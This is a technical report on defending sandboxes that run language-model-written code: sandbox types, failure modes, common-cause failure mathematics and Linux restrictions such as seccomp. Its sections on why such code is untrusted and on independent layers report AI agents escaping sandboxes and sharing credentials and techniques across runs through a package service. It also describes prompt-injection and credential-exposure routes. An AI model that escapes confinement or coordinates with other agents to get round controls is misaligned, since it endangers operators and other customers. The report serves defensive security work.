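# Defence in depth for AI-generated code: limiting the damage when a sandbox fails

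## How AI-generated code is run, and four ways a sandbox can fail

A sandbox is an environment that runs untrusted code while limiting what that code can reach. Web browsers use sandboxes to run code from web pages, and cloud companies use them to run customers' programs. Sandboxes now also run code written by language models. For example, a model asked to analyse a spreadsheet writes a short Python program, a sandbox runs it, and the model reads the output and continues the task.

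Sandboxes sometimes fail because their software has bugs or because people misconfigure them. Defence in depth means protecting one objective with several controls, so that the objective is still met if one control fails. For AI-generated code, the objective is usually to keep a program away from other people's data, the operator's systems and the open internet. This report covers the controls that can still do this after the sandbox has failed.

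The host is the physical or virtual machine on which sandboxes run. Its kernel is the core of the operating system and controls hardware, memory, files and processes. An ordinary program cannot access these directly, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things such as open a file or start a process. Much of the difference between sandboxes is in which kernel receives these requests.

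### From a proposed command to a result

A language model only produces text, so a separate program has to run any code it writes. OpenAI explains that with the shell tool it offers developers, the model can only propose a command, and an ordinary program called an orchestrator runs it and passes the output back. OpenAI also describes how this works in Codex, its coding agent. Each time the program queries the model, the model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools.

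Designers can put the orchestrator, the program that calls the model, inside the sandbox or outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, keeps it outside. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes an evaluation framework, Inspect, that runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model under test requests. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first version of its hosted agent service in which the orchestrator shared one container with the session log and the code that the model wrote. The engineers later moved the orchestrator out. It now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string.

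A sandbox covers only the work that the orchestrator sends into it. In Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's own code runs in the main process, and only what the tool requests through the sandbox interface runs in the container. Cutting the container's network access therefore does not restrict a web-search tool that runs outside it. The string that the sandbox returns also needs careful handling, because untrusted code produced it. UK AISI expects that sandboxed agents may one day use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own Python code.

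### Which kernel answers the code

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the host. When Python in a container opens a file, the host's kernel handles the request, just as it would for any other program on the machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, ranks containers as the most common choice for running AI-generated code. It describes a system that creates a fresh Docker container for each task and destroys it when the task ends.

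A userspace kernel is an ordinary program that answers the code's system calls in place of the host kernel. The main example is the open-source project gVisor, whose kernel-like component is called the Sentry. In an example from gVisor's developers, a process requests its own identification number. The Sentry intercepts the call, looks up the number in a table it keeps for the sandbox, and replies without involving the host kernel. Other requests need some help from the host kernel. When one process in the sandbox waits for data from another, the Sentry may make a host call to handle the waiting, but it composes that call itself rather than forwarding the one the code made.

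A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor. The code inside can use every feature of that guest kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the microVM software that Amazon built for its Lambda and Fargate services. The software is designed to treat both the code and the guest kernel as untrusted, and relies on the processor's virtualisation hardware and a small host program, the virtual machine monitor, to confine them.

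The host program that creates and runs a sandbox is its runtime. In a microVM this is the virtual machine monitor, in gVisor the Sentry, and in a container system a container runtime such as runc. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, arrange these parts in four layers, from the code at the top to the host kernel at the bottom:

| Layer | Container | Userspace kernel | MicroVM |
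|---|---|---|---|
| Code | AI-written program | AI-written program | AI-written program |
| Kernel that answers its system calls | The host's own | The Sentry | A guest kernel |
| Runtime | Container runtime, which sets up the sandbox | The Sentry again | Virtual machine monitor |
| Host kernel | Answers the code directly | Answers the Sentry | Answers the monitor |

The container column has one fewer layer than it lists, because its second and last rows are the same kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov saw this from inside the container product they tested, where the kernel's version string was identical to the host's. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore applies in the sandbox exactly as it does on the host.

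They also ran the same work on five products and counted the different kinds of system call that each runtime made to the host. On the heavier task, which loaded two common Python data libraries a hundred times, the three microVM products made between 8 and 25 kinds of call, gVisor made 41 and the container product 62. The ranking changed when they counted how many of 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws the code could reach. It could reach 5 under gVisor, 7 under one microVM product, 11 under the container product, and 11 and 12 under the other two microVM products. Exploiting a feature is much harder than reaching it, and success depends partly on the version of the kernel inside the sandbox. Still, the type of sandbox shows a designer where the boundary lies but rather little about how well a particular product enforces it. The study also covers only a single operator running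 code on its own machines, so its figures do not carry over directly to services that must keep customers apart.

Operators still choose containers largely because they start faster and use less memory than virtual machines. A conventional virtual machine takes seconds to start and reserves memory for a whole operating system. Firecracker made this gap much smaller. Agache and colleagues report that its microVMs start running application code in less than 125 milliseconds and that each needs less than 5 megabytes of extra memory.

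### Four failures

The four kinds of sandbox failure below differ in what the code controls or reaches afterwards. A safeguard that helps with one kind may be useless for another.

In an *inner failure*, the code gains full control inside the sandbox, but the sandbox's outer boundary holds. For example, a Python program might start as an ordinary user in its container and become root, the administrator. It can then read and change every file in the container and switch off any monitoring that runs there, but it cannot see other containers. UK AISI tells Inspect users to expect this, since a capable model may well get root in its container. In a microVM, the code may also take control of the guest kernel. The damage is not necessarily small, because the code keeps whatever access the operator gave the sandbox, as gVisor's developers point out. That access may include a customer's file or a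 password.

In a *runtime failure*, the code gains control of the runtime process on the host, but not of the host's kernel. For example, a virtual machine monitor imitates a network card for its guest, and a mistake in that part of the monitor lets the guest's code take the monitor over. The code then runs on the host with the monitor's rights, so the damage it can do depends on what those rights are. gVisor's *Security Model* describes restrictions on the system calls that the Sentry can make to the host, in case an attacker has already exploited the Sentry. It cannot make calls that create network sockets unless host networking is enabled, or calls that open files unless an option named directfs is enabled. The same document says that the support programs for virtual machines often run with no sandbox of their own. gVisor's developers are comparing their product with a rival here, but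 Andronchik and Lokhmakov found examples of both practices among microVMs. Firecracker restricts its own system calls on every thread, while the monitor in another product did so on none. Containers differ because code in a running container already talks to the host kernel, so it can attack the kernel without going through the runtime.

A *host failure* means that the code gains control of the host's kernel. For example, a program in a container may exploit a kernel flaw to run its own instructions in the kernel. It can then change or ignore anything the kernel enforces, including file permissions, memory limits and the separation between containers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which argues for stronger isolation of generated code, notes that one such flaw is enough to escape a container. A kernel bug that affects one container also affects every other container on the machine,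 which is the starting point for *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design that gives each agent job its own microVM. If the host is itself a virtual machine, the physical machine beneath it has a separate kernel, which may still confine the code.

In a *service failure*, the code reaches a forbidden place through a service it is allowed to use, without breaking the sandbox. For example, a sandbox might have no route to the internet but have permission to send reports through the company's mail server. The code could then email a confidential file to an outside address, even with every layer in the table above working as intended. gVisor's developers mention reachable services and other programming interfaces as ways round their product, and conclude that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

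*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, places the host to the south of the sandbox and all other machines to the north. Runtime and host failures cross the southern boundary, service failures cross the northern one, and an inner failure on its own crosses neither. A microVM improves on a container by strengthening the southern boundary, which does little about service failures.

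One failure can lead to another. Root access in the container may make the runtime easier to attack, and control of the runtime may give the code access to the kernel. But the four failures don't have to happen in order. A service failure can occur on its own, and a kernel flaw can let an ordinary process in a container cause a host failure directly.

### What causes them

None of the four definitions mentions a cause. Three causes account for most cases, and each can produce more than one kind of failure.

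A software flaw is the most familiar cause of failure. A flaw in a guest kernel causes an inner failure, one in a virtual machine monitor causes a runtime failure, one in the host kernel causes a host failure, and one in a mail server causes a service failure.

A wrong setting can do as much damage as a software flaw. The documentation for Inspect gives several examples. If an operator supplies no configuration file, Inspect generates one that cuts the container's network. A custom file replaces the generated one entirely, including the network rule, and Docker Compose, the tool that reads the file, allows outbound internet access by default. An operator who only wanted to raise a memory limit can accidentally connect the sandbox to the internet. Other settings expose the host. UK AISI warns about privileged containers and containers with access to the Docker socket, the channel through which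 programs send commands to Docker. It also warns about host directories that a sandbox can write to, because an agent could change the configuration there and give later sandboxes more privileges than intended. Inspect now blocks writable host directories unless the operator explicitly allows them.

In the remaining kind of failure, code uses a permitted route in an unplanned way. Anthropic's first design for its agent service was vulnerable to this because the generated code ran in the same container as the service's credentials. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment, which it was allowed to do, and could then use the credentials to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic's engineers considered giving the credentials narrower rights, but relying on that would have meant assuming what the model could not do with a limited credential. They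 instead moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach.

These causes need different remedies. Updates repair flaws, and a configuration audit can find wrong settings. A permitted route may involve neither a bug nor a wrong setting, so someone has to ask what else it could carry. The damage depends on the failure, whatever its cause. Code that controls the host's kernel is equally dangerous to neighbouring customers whether it got in through a programming mistake or a careless line in a configuration file.

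### Why the code is untrusted with no attacker in sight

There are good reasons to treat AI-generated code as hostile, even though it differs from what security engineers usually call untrusted code, which is code written by a stranger. The operator has often chosen the model, and the customer who asked for the program wants it to work.

Nobody reads the code before it runs. The loop that OpenAI describes can go through many tool calls before the user sees a message. Such a system is meant to be fast, and having a person approve every program would remove most of that speed. Without that review, a mistake that would be an ordinary slip in a human programmer's draft, such as deleting the wrong directory, takes effect. UK AISI names accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary concern behind its toolkit.

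In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them instead of the user's request. A customer may upload such a document without knowing about the hidden instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that attacks adapted to the defence they faced had a 50% success rate across eight defences against indirect prompt injection. The survey also describes harm that involves no attacker. A badly worded request can override the system's instructions, and the model's behaviour can drift over a long conversation.

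Repetition also adds risk, because an error rate that would be excellent for a human programmer can mean a weekly incident in a service that runs thousands of programs a day. Suppose that one program in 10,000 does something dangerous, and that a service runs 10,000 programs a day. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous program is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, each day and 99.9% over a week. The rate is invented, and independence is a generous assumption, since a single poisoned document that many customers upload would cause a cluster of failures.

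Finally, a capable model may search for gaps in the sandbox, because using one can be a way to finish its task. Models left their sandboxes in tests and incidents in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a developer's own account of one case from July.

An engineer does not have to decide which of these is the most likely. Prasakis's threat model gives the agent full privileges inside the sandbox, whether it has read a malicious instruction or made a dangerous mistake of its own. In the terms used above, he takes the inner failure as given. This is a sensible starting point for a designer because it removes the need to predict how a model will behave. In practice, people often take far fewer precautions. In an informal survey that Prasakis ran mostly among his own professional and student networks, fewer than 40% of the people who used coding agents ran them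 in a sandbox at all. He treats the result as anecdotal, and the sample of 68 users is small.

### The example service

The test case from here on is an invented service that runs model-written Python for many customers. It closely resembles real products. Anthropic's code execution tool for developers, for example, also runs a model's commands in a container and returns the results. That container has no internet access, and the code can use only the libraries already installed, whereas sandboxes in the invented service can install more.

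A customer uploads a spreadsheet of past sales and asks for a forecast. The model writes a Python program, and an orchestrator outside the sandbox sends it to a container sandbox, one of 20 on its host. The program reads the spreadsheet and gets a forecasting library from a package broker, an internal service that supplies software packages so that sandboxes need not contact public registries. The program accesses the broker with a credential that all the sandboxes share and that allows both reading and writing. It then computes the forecast and saves it to a file, which the orchestrator returns to the customer.

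Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox, a host or a cluster of hosts. The example service has a single egress filter, a firewall that runs on the host. It lets the sandboxes reach the broker and blocks other destinations.

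## When several layers protect better than one

Two controls stand between a program in the example service and the open internet: the container, and the egress filter on the host. Most engineers would expect two controls to be safer than one. The argument behind that expectation has three premises:

1. Any single layer can fail.
2. When one layer fails, another still stands between the failure and the harm.
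3. The layers do not fail together.

If all three are true, harm is less likely than it would be with either layer alone.

Any layer can fail. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* reported in 1975 that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose computer systems and had succeeded every time.

Whether another layer helps depends on the harm the designer wants to prevent. The egress filter can stop a program from sending a spreadsheet to an outside server, but not from reading another customer's spreadsheet on the same host, because that never crosses the network. A designer therefore learns very little from counting controls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried seven hardening measures on five sandbox products. They declined to rank the products by how many measures each supported, because the seven are gVisor's main means of isolation but only an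 extra for a microVM, which already has a hypervisor.

The premise that layers do not fail together is much harder to establish, and most of the benefit depends on it.

### Redundancy, least privilege and the origin of the term

Redundancy means having several copies of the same control. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use the internet's 13 root name servers as an example. The servers are in different places and any one can do the job, so a fire or flood at one site does little harm. But if all 13 ran the same software, an attacker who found a flaw in it could break into all of them with hardly more effort than breaking into one. Protecting against that requires diversity, meaning deliberate differences between the copies. A second firewall with the same software and rules helps if the first loses power, but any mistake in the rules will be in both.

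Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the rights needed for the job. It limits what a component can do, whereas defence in depth adds another barrier. Making the example service's shared broker credential read-only would apply least privilege. It would not add a layer, but it would reduce the damage a program could do by misusing the credential.

*Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the term "defence in depth" to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep networks of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would not break through the whole army. The people in charge of safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the metaphor and spoke of "lines of defense". Their last line was a shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor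 to save its operators. The full term seems to have entered nuclear engineering in 1958.

A government report on reactor accidents had made the argument a year earlier. According to the passage quoted in NRC (2016), the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". That is reassuring only if whatever destroyed the core would leave the other two lines intact. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that even people in the nuclear field have not always used or defined "defence in depth" consistently.

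Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting computer systems, none of them called defence in depth. The closest is separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys held by different people or programs, so no single accident or deception is enough to open it. This works only if the keys are kept apart, because two keys kept together are as easy to steal as one.

### What common causes do to the numbers

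Suppose three layers protect the same objective, and a dangerous program has a 0.1 chance of getting past each. If the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats several layers together. Reliability engineers often represent it with the beta-factor model, which splits each layer's chance of failure into two parts. A fraction β of the failures hits every layer at once, and the rest are the layer's own. With *n* layers that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

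βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a fifth of failures are common-cause, three layers give 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205. This is some twenty times worse than the figure for independent layers. Nearly all of it comes from the shared part, which extra layers do nothing to reduce:

| Number of layers | No shared failures | 5% shared | 20% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.0264 |
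| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0059 | 0.0205 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.0200 |

When a fifth of failures are shared, a second layer adds substantial protection but a fourth adds almost none. A designer with three layers would reduce the risk far more by halving the shared fraction, which lowers the total failure probability to about 0.011.

A common objection to layering is that every layer adds complexity and may bring flaws of its own. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple for this reason. A mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, because normal users never try that path. Somebody has to find it by inspection, which works only on small designs. In the last column of the table, a fourth layer lowers the chance of harm by less than 0.0005. If the layer's own flaws raise the chance by more than that, adding it makes the system less safe.

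How much a flawed layer helps depends on what the code would gain by taking it over. The code would gain little from a firewall that only drops traffic, but a lot from a service that interprets complicated requests and holds credentials. Designers often count such a service as a safeguard. OpenAI's internal package service was meant to keep sandboxes from contacting the outside world directly, but in July 2026 it became the main way out. The complexity objection is therefore a good reason to reject some layers, but it has much less force against a simple control with few permissions of its own.

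### Many runs, and runs that learn from one another

The figure of 0.001 is for a single dangerous program. If the example service has 60 hosts with 20 sandboxes each, it can run 1,200 programs at once. In the worst case, all of them are trying to escape. If each has a 0.001 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. At 0.0205 per run, at least one escape is practically certain.

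These runs may not be independent either. If all 60 hosts run the same kernel, escapes will tend to cluster, with many days without any and an occasional day when a large share of the hosts are compromised.

Runs that share discoveries are a more serious problem. With the same three layers, suppose each run has a 0.1 chance of finding a way past the next unbroken layer. If every run starts from nothing, it must get past all three by itself, and an escape takes 1,000 runs on average. If later runs can read notes on what worked in earlier ones, each layer takes ten runs on average, so an escape takes about 30. A fourth layer would raise the average from 1,000 runs to 10,000 if the runs were separate, but only from about 30 to 40 if they shared notes.

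In its August 2026 technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes how agents in separate evaluation runs used the package service as a message board to pass on commands, credentials and techniques that worked. The company warns other organisations to expect agents that build on one another's progress and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

An operator can restore the better figure by repairing or resetting a broken layer before the next run can use the gap. The calculation must therefore account for detection, because three unmonitored layers can fail one at a time over several weeks.

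All of these numbers are fixed probabilities, which describe an adaptive attacker poorly. An operator can count how often programs delete the wrong directory by accident, and last month's rate is a fair guide to next month's. But an attacker who has found a hole will keep using it, so the layer's chance of failing against that attacker jumps from 0.1 to nearly 1 and stays there until someone closes the hole. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly observed that one could calculate how long it takes to guess a password, but that nobody could reliably estimate how long it takes to find a programming error. Capable models make such estimates even less reliable, because they shorten the search by an amount that changes with each new model.

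Littlewood and Strigini accept that intrusions follow a different pattern once attackers know of a hole, but they still defend using probability in security. The attacker may know exactly what he is doing, but the defender does not know when the next new attack will come or whether it will work. On this view, a probability of 0.1 expresses how strongly a designer believes that the code will get past a layer. Such probabilities are poor forecasts, but a designer can use them to show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions, as when comparing a fourth layer with a smaller shared fraction.

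### Do separate layers fail separately?

The best-known test of independence comes from software reliability. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and a majority vote decides the output. The method could be as reliable as engineers expected only if the versions failed independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random test cases before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all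 27 on a million further cases and checked the answers against a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together in two cases. Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, only about 126 cases would have involved joint failures, a tenth of the actual number.

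This happened because different people had made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but limited precision can make them differ in borderline cases. Several others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Keeping the programmers apart did not prevent this, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all occurred at both universities.

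Their paper also contains a good example of the false confidence that critics of layering fear. Some advocates of N-version programming had argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the versions would make up the difference. Someone even suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The same can happen with sandboxes when the team running the container postpones an update because there is a firewall, and the team running the firewall allows a broad exception because there is a container. Each team relies on the other, and both layers become weaker. The critics are right that people behave this way. The remedy is to hold each layer to the standard it would need if it were the only one, and to multiply their failure probabilities only after someone has searched for shared causes and found none.

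The experiment's results may not fully carry over to sandboxes. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested only one application and that the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments of this kind found that multi-version systems were much more reliable on average than single versions, but much less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no test can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

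Interest in N-version programming is returning because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. An operator could get three versions of a traffic filter from a model in an afternoon. But all three would come from the same training, a stronger common influence than any the students had, so it would be unwise to assume that they fail independently.

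The layers around a sandbox differ from the students' programs in one helpful way, which is that they do different jobs. The person who writes a firewall and the person who writes a kernel are solving different problems, and have less opportunity to make the same mistake. But failures can also coincide because of the attacks, even when the layers have no fault in common. Littlewood and Strigini show this with two intrusion detection systems, A and B, which watch for hostile activity. Some attacks are harder to detect than others. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be its average over all the attacks that are likely to occur, with θ_B(x) and Q_B defined in the same way for B. The chance that both miss the next attack is

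Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, cov, measures how much the two systems tend to be weak against the same attacks. It is zero if there is no such tendency and negative if each tends to be strong against attacks where the other is weak.

For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack, and A misses 20% of the first kind and none of the second, or 10% on average. If B has the same weakness, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the first kind get past both, which is 2% of all attacks. If B instead misses 10% of each kind, 1% of all attacks get past both, as independence would predict. If B misses 20% of the second kind and none of the first, no attacks get past both. B misses 10% of attacks on average in all three cases, so that average would not help a designer choose between the three versions of B.

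An excellent layer and a mediocre one with different weaknesses can therefore protect better than two excellent layers with the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini recommend that each layer be especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. They also admit that nobody can know the θ functions in full, since that would require knowing how each system performs against every possible attack. A designer can still estimate how a layer performs against each broad type of attack, and for sandboxes the four kinds of failure are a reasonable place to start.

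### Layers that share a kernel

Linux builds a container out of several kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other processes on the machine. System-call filters block requests the code does not need to make. Read-only mounts prevent it from changing certain files, and control groups cap the memory and processor time it can use. These controls do different jobs, so a program that is merely trying to overwrite a file does not face four layers of protection.

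The host kernel enforces all four layers, so a host failure defeats them together. In the beta-factor model, the shared fraction for this failure is 100%, so the four layers protect against it no better than one would. The example service's egress filter runs on the same host, so it fails too.

A system-call filter can still make a host failure less likely, because it keeps the code away from parts of the kernel that may contain flaws. Control groups stop a program that uses too much memory by accident, which is much more common than an attack on the kernel. But any protection meant to keep working after the kernel is compromised has to be outside that kernel.

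A firewall on a separate machine is the simplest example. It has its own kernel, and the host's traffic has to pass through it even if the host is compromised. It is independent only while the host cannot change its rules. If an engineer leaves the firewall's administrator password on the host, code that takes over the host can open the firewall too. The firewall also does not protect the files of the other 19 customers on the compromised host. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, such as the kernel that serves all 20 sandboxes.

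OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion about independence in its technical report, calling for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security objective, spread across prevention, detection and mitigation. Under the company's plan, high-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Separate sets of network restrictions apply at the sandbox and in the infrastructure of the surrounding cluster, and further controls are meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. The plan reflects what OpenAI came to believe after a serious failure, but it is not evidence that the new design works.

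OpenAI argues that with several independent controls, a group of agents would have to get around all of them simultaneously, but this is true only if a broken control does not stay broken. Agents that keep notes can get around the controls one after another, as the agents in July did with parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The report is more convincing when it warns that security can decay unnoticed, since several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. Layers that were independent when installed may therefore no longer be so a year later.

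### Spending the money on one strong boundary

A sceptic could accept everything above and still argue that, because independent layers are so hard to achieve, the operator might do better to spend the whole budget on one excellent boundary.

The beta-factor model supports this objection. Adding a second layer as good as the first lowers the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.01 if the layers fail independently, but only to 0.0264 if a fifth of failures are shared. Making the first layer ten times stronger also lowers it to 0.01, without the risk of shared failures. If the two options need the same resources, the stronger boundary is at least as good. Moving from containers to microVMs may be such an improvement.

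But the operator has to know that the boundary is ten times stronger, and this is difficult to show. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that seem logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence. The evidence from software reliability also leans towards diversity. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, report that in the known experiments diverse software was more reliable on average than a single version. A very good single version may be an exception.

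A boundary also protects only against failures that cross it. Suppose a dangerous program has a 0.05 chance of getting data out by breaking through to the host and another 0.05 chance of doing so through a permitted service. A perfect boundary around the sandbox removes only the first risk, leaving a total of 0.05. Two ordinary controls, one on each route and each stopping four attempts in five, reduce the total to about 0.02. The operator of the example service would probably be right to buy a stronger boundary first, since 20 customers share one kernel. After that, spending even a lot more on the boundary would not protect the package broker, which has a shared read-and-write credential.

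## Restricting system calls and process privileges

An operator can strengthen a sandbox's boundary without switching to another type of sandbox, by using tools in the Linux kernel to remove powers that a process does not need. The operator can restrict the AI-written program, the runtime that confines it, or both. This choice determines whether the restriction still helps after the sandbox fails.

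### How a system-call filter works

Linux offers programs more than 300 system calls, and a program that forecasts sales needs only some of them. Each of the others runs kernel code that may contain a flaw. Seccomp, short for "secure computing", is a Linux feature that blocks calls a process doesn't need.

The software that starts the sandbox loads a filter, which is a very small program, into the kernel before the untrusted code begins. From then on, every system call goes through the same steps:

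1. The sandboxed program makes a call, for example to open a file.
2. Before acting on the call, the kernel runs the filter. The filter receives the number that identifies the call, its arguments (up to six), and a code for the type of processor.
3. The filter returns a verdict. It can allow the call, refuse it with an error code, or kill the process. It can also allow the call and log it.
4. The kernel carries out the verdict. If the filter refuses a call, the kernel code behind that call never runs.

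Suppose the forecasting program tries to mount a disk, which forecasting does not require. The filter blocks the system call, Python reports an error, and the program either continues without the disk or stops.

The sandboxed program cannot remove the filter. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, any child process inherits it, and it stays in place when a process starts a different program. A process may be able to add more filters, but these can only tighten the rules, because the kernel runs all the filters and applies the most restrictive result.

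A filter can check only the numbers passed in a system call and cannot read the memory they refer to. When a program opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, so a filter can block opening files altogether but cannot allow one file and forbid another. The destination of a network connection is also in memory, so a filter cannot restrict the program to contacting only the package broker.

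This limit is deliberate. If a filter read the file name, another part of the program could change the name between the check and the kernel's use of it. The Linux kernel documentation page *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes a workaround in which the filter passes a call to a separate supervisor program. The supervisor can read the memory, but it has to copy the arguments before it decides, or the same problem returns. It is also one more program that must be free of mistakes. The documentation warns that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers.

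### Privileges and access rules

The root user traditionally passes every permission check, but Linux divides root's power into capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. The kernel that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested has 41 capabilities. A program that becomes root in its container still cannot use a capability that the operator has removed.

Some programs run with their owner's rights, often root's, no matter who starts them. The no_new_privs flag prevents a process from gaining rights this way. An ordinary process must set the flag before it can install a seccomp filter. Without this rule, according to the Linux man-pages, an attacker could write a filter that makes a request to give up root rights appear to succeed without taking effect. A privileged program started under that filter would still be root when it ran code its author meant to run without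 root rights.

A user namespace gives a process one identity inside the sandbox and another outside it. The process can be root inside, which some software installers require, while the host treats it as an ordinary user. However, if the sandboxed code can create its own user namespaces, it gains access to kernel features that once only root could use. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked for 14 features with a history of security flaws, including the creation of user namespaces.

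Mandatory access control lets an administrator set rules about which files and other resources a program may use, and the program's user cannot override them. AppArmor identifies files by their paths, and SELinux uses labels attached to files and processes. Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict itself without an administrator's help. These rules also apply to root, and *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to protect its system-call filter, which a privileged attacker could otherwise change.

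| Restriction | A rule that only it can enforce |
|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | The process may not make this kind of system call at all |
| Capabilities | The process is root but may not change network settings |
| no_new_privs | Starting another program never gives the process more rights |
| User namespace | The process is root inside the sandbox and an ordinary user outside |
| Mandatory access control | The process may read this directory and no other, even as root |

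Most operators will want to combine several of these restrictions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives a sample configuration for a sandbox on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The code runs under gVisor as an ordinary user, with no capabilities, no way to gain privileges and the default seccomp profile. This configuration is a sensible starting point, but the paper has no measurements of how well it works.

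### Restricting the code or restricting the runtime

In the example service, a filter on the Python program limits the system calls it can make to the host's kernel, mainly to prevent a host failure. The filter keeps working after an inner failure, because becoming root in the container does not remove it. A filter inside a microVM is enforced by the guest kernel, so it is useless once the code controls that kernel.

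Code that takes over a sandbox runtime, such as a virtual machine monitor, can make any system call the runtime is allowed to make. A filter on the runtime reduces the number of calls allowed, and it still works after the runtime fails because the host kernel enforces it.

The filter on a runtime can also be much tighter than one on AI-written code, because the runtime's developers know exactly what their program does. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Firecracker's filter allows 55 system calls and the Sentry's allows 84. Docker's default profile, which has to suit almost any program, allows 361 unconditionally in the 2026 release they checked. Even the tight filters allow more calls than the runtimes made in the heavier test, where Firecracker made only 13 kinds of call and the Sentry 41. Some of the unused calls may be necessary for tasks that a short test does not cover, so an operator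 should not cut a filter down to the calls made in one test.

Firecracker includes a program called the jailer, which restricts the monitor before the guest starts. According to Agache and colleagues, the jailer gives the monitor a private directory in place of the host's file system, puts it in its own namespaces and drops its privileges. The directory holds only what that microVM needs, such as its disk image. If the runtime failed, the code would still be inside another small sandbox, where it could reach one customer's disk image but not those of other customers on the host.

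The general pattern is to let a runtime use its privileges during setup and remove them before it handles anything untrusted. Users benefit only if the product follows this pattern. E2B, the Firecracker-based product in the study, instead ran the monitor as root on the host with all 41 capabilities. Firecracker's own filter still applied, so a runtime failure would not have given the code free use of those capabilities. But allowed calls would still have opened files with root's access, which is the sort of access the jailer's private directory is meant to remove.

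gVisor's developers apply the same pattern to the Sentry. In gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, they explain that it runs with the fewest privileges it can work with. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry keeps only a handful of capabilities, and they concluded that removing more would break it.

These protective programs can have flaws too. In 2026 Firecracker's developers disclosed a flaw in its jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host, and released a fix the same day. This is an example of the complexity objection, but a weak argument against jailers in general, because without a jailer, code that takes over a monitor running as root may be able to overwrite the host's files without exploiting another flaw.

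Neither filter works once code controls the host's kernel, because that kernel enforces both. The code can skip the check, and it no longer needs to make system calls. Capabilities, namespaces and mandatory access control fail for the same reason.

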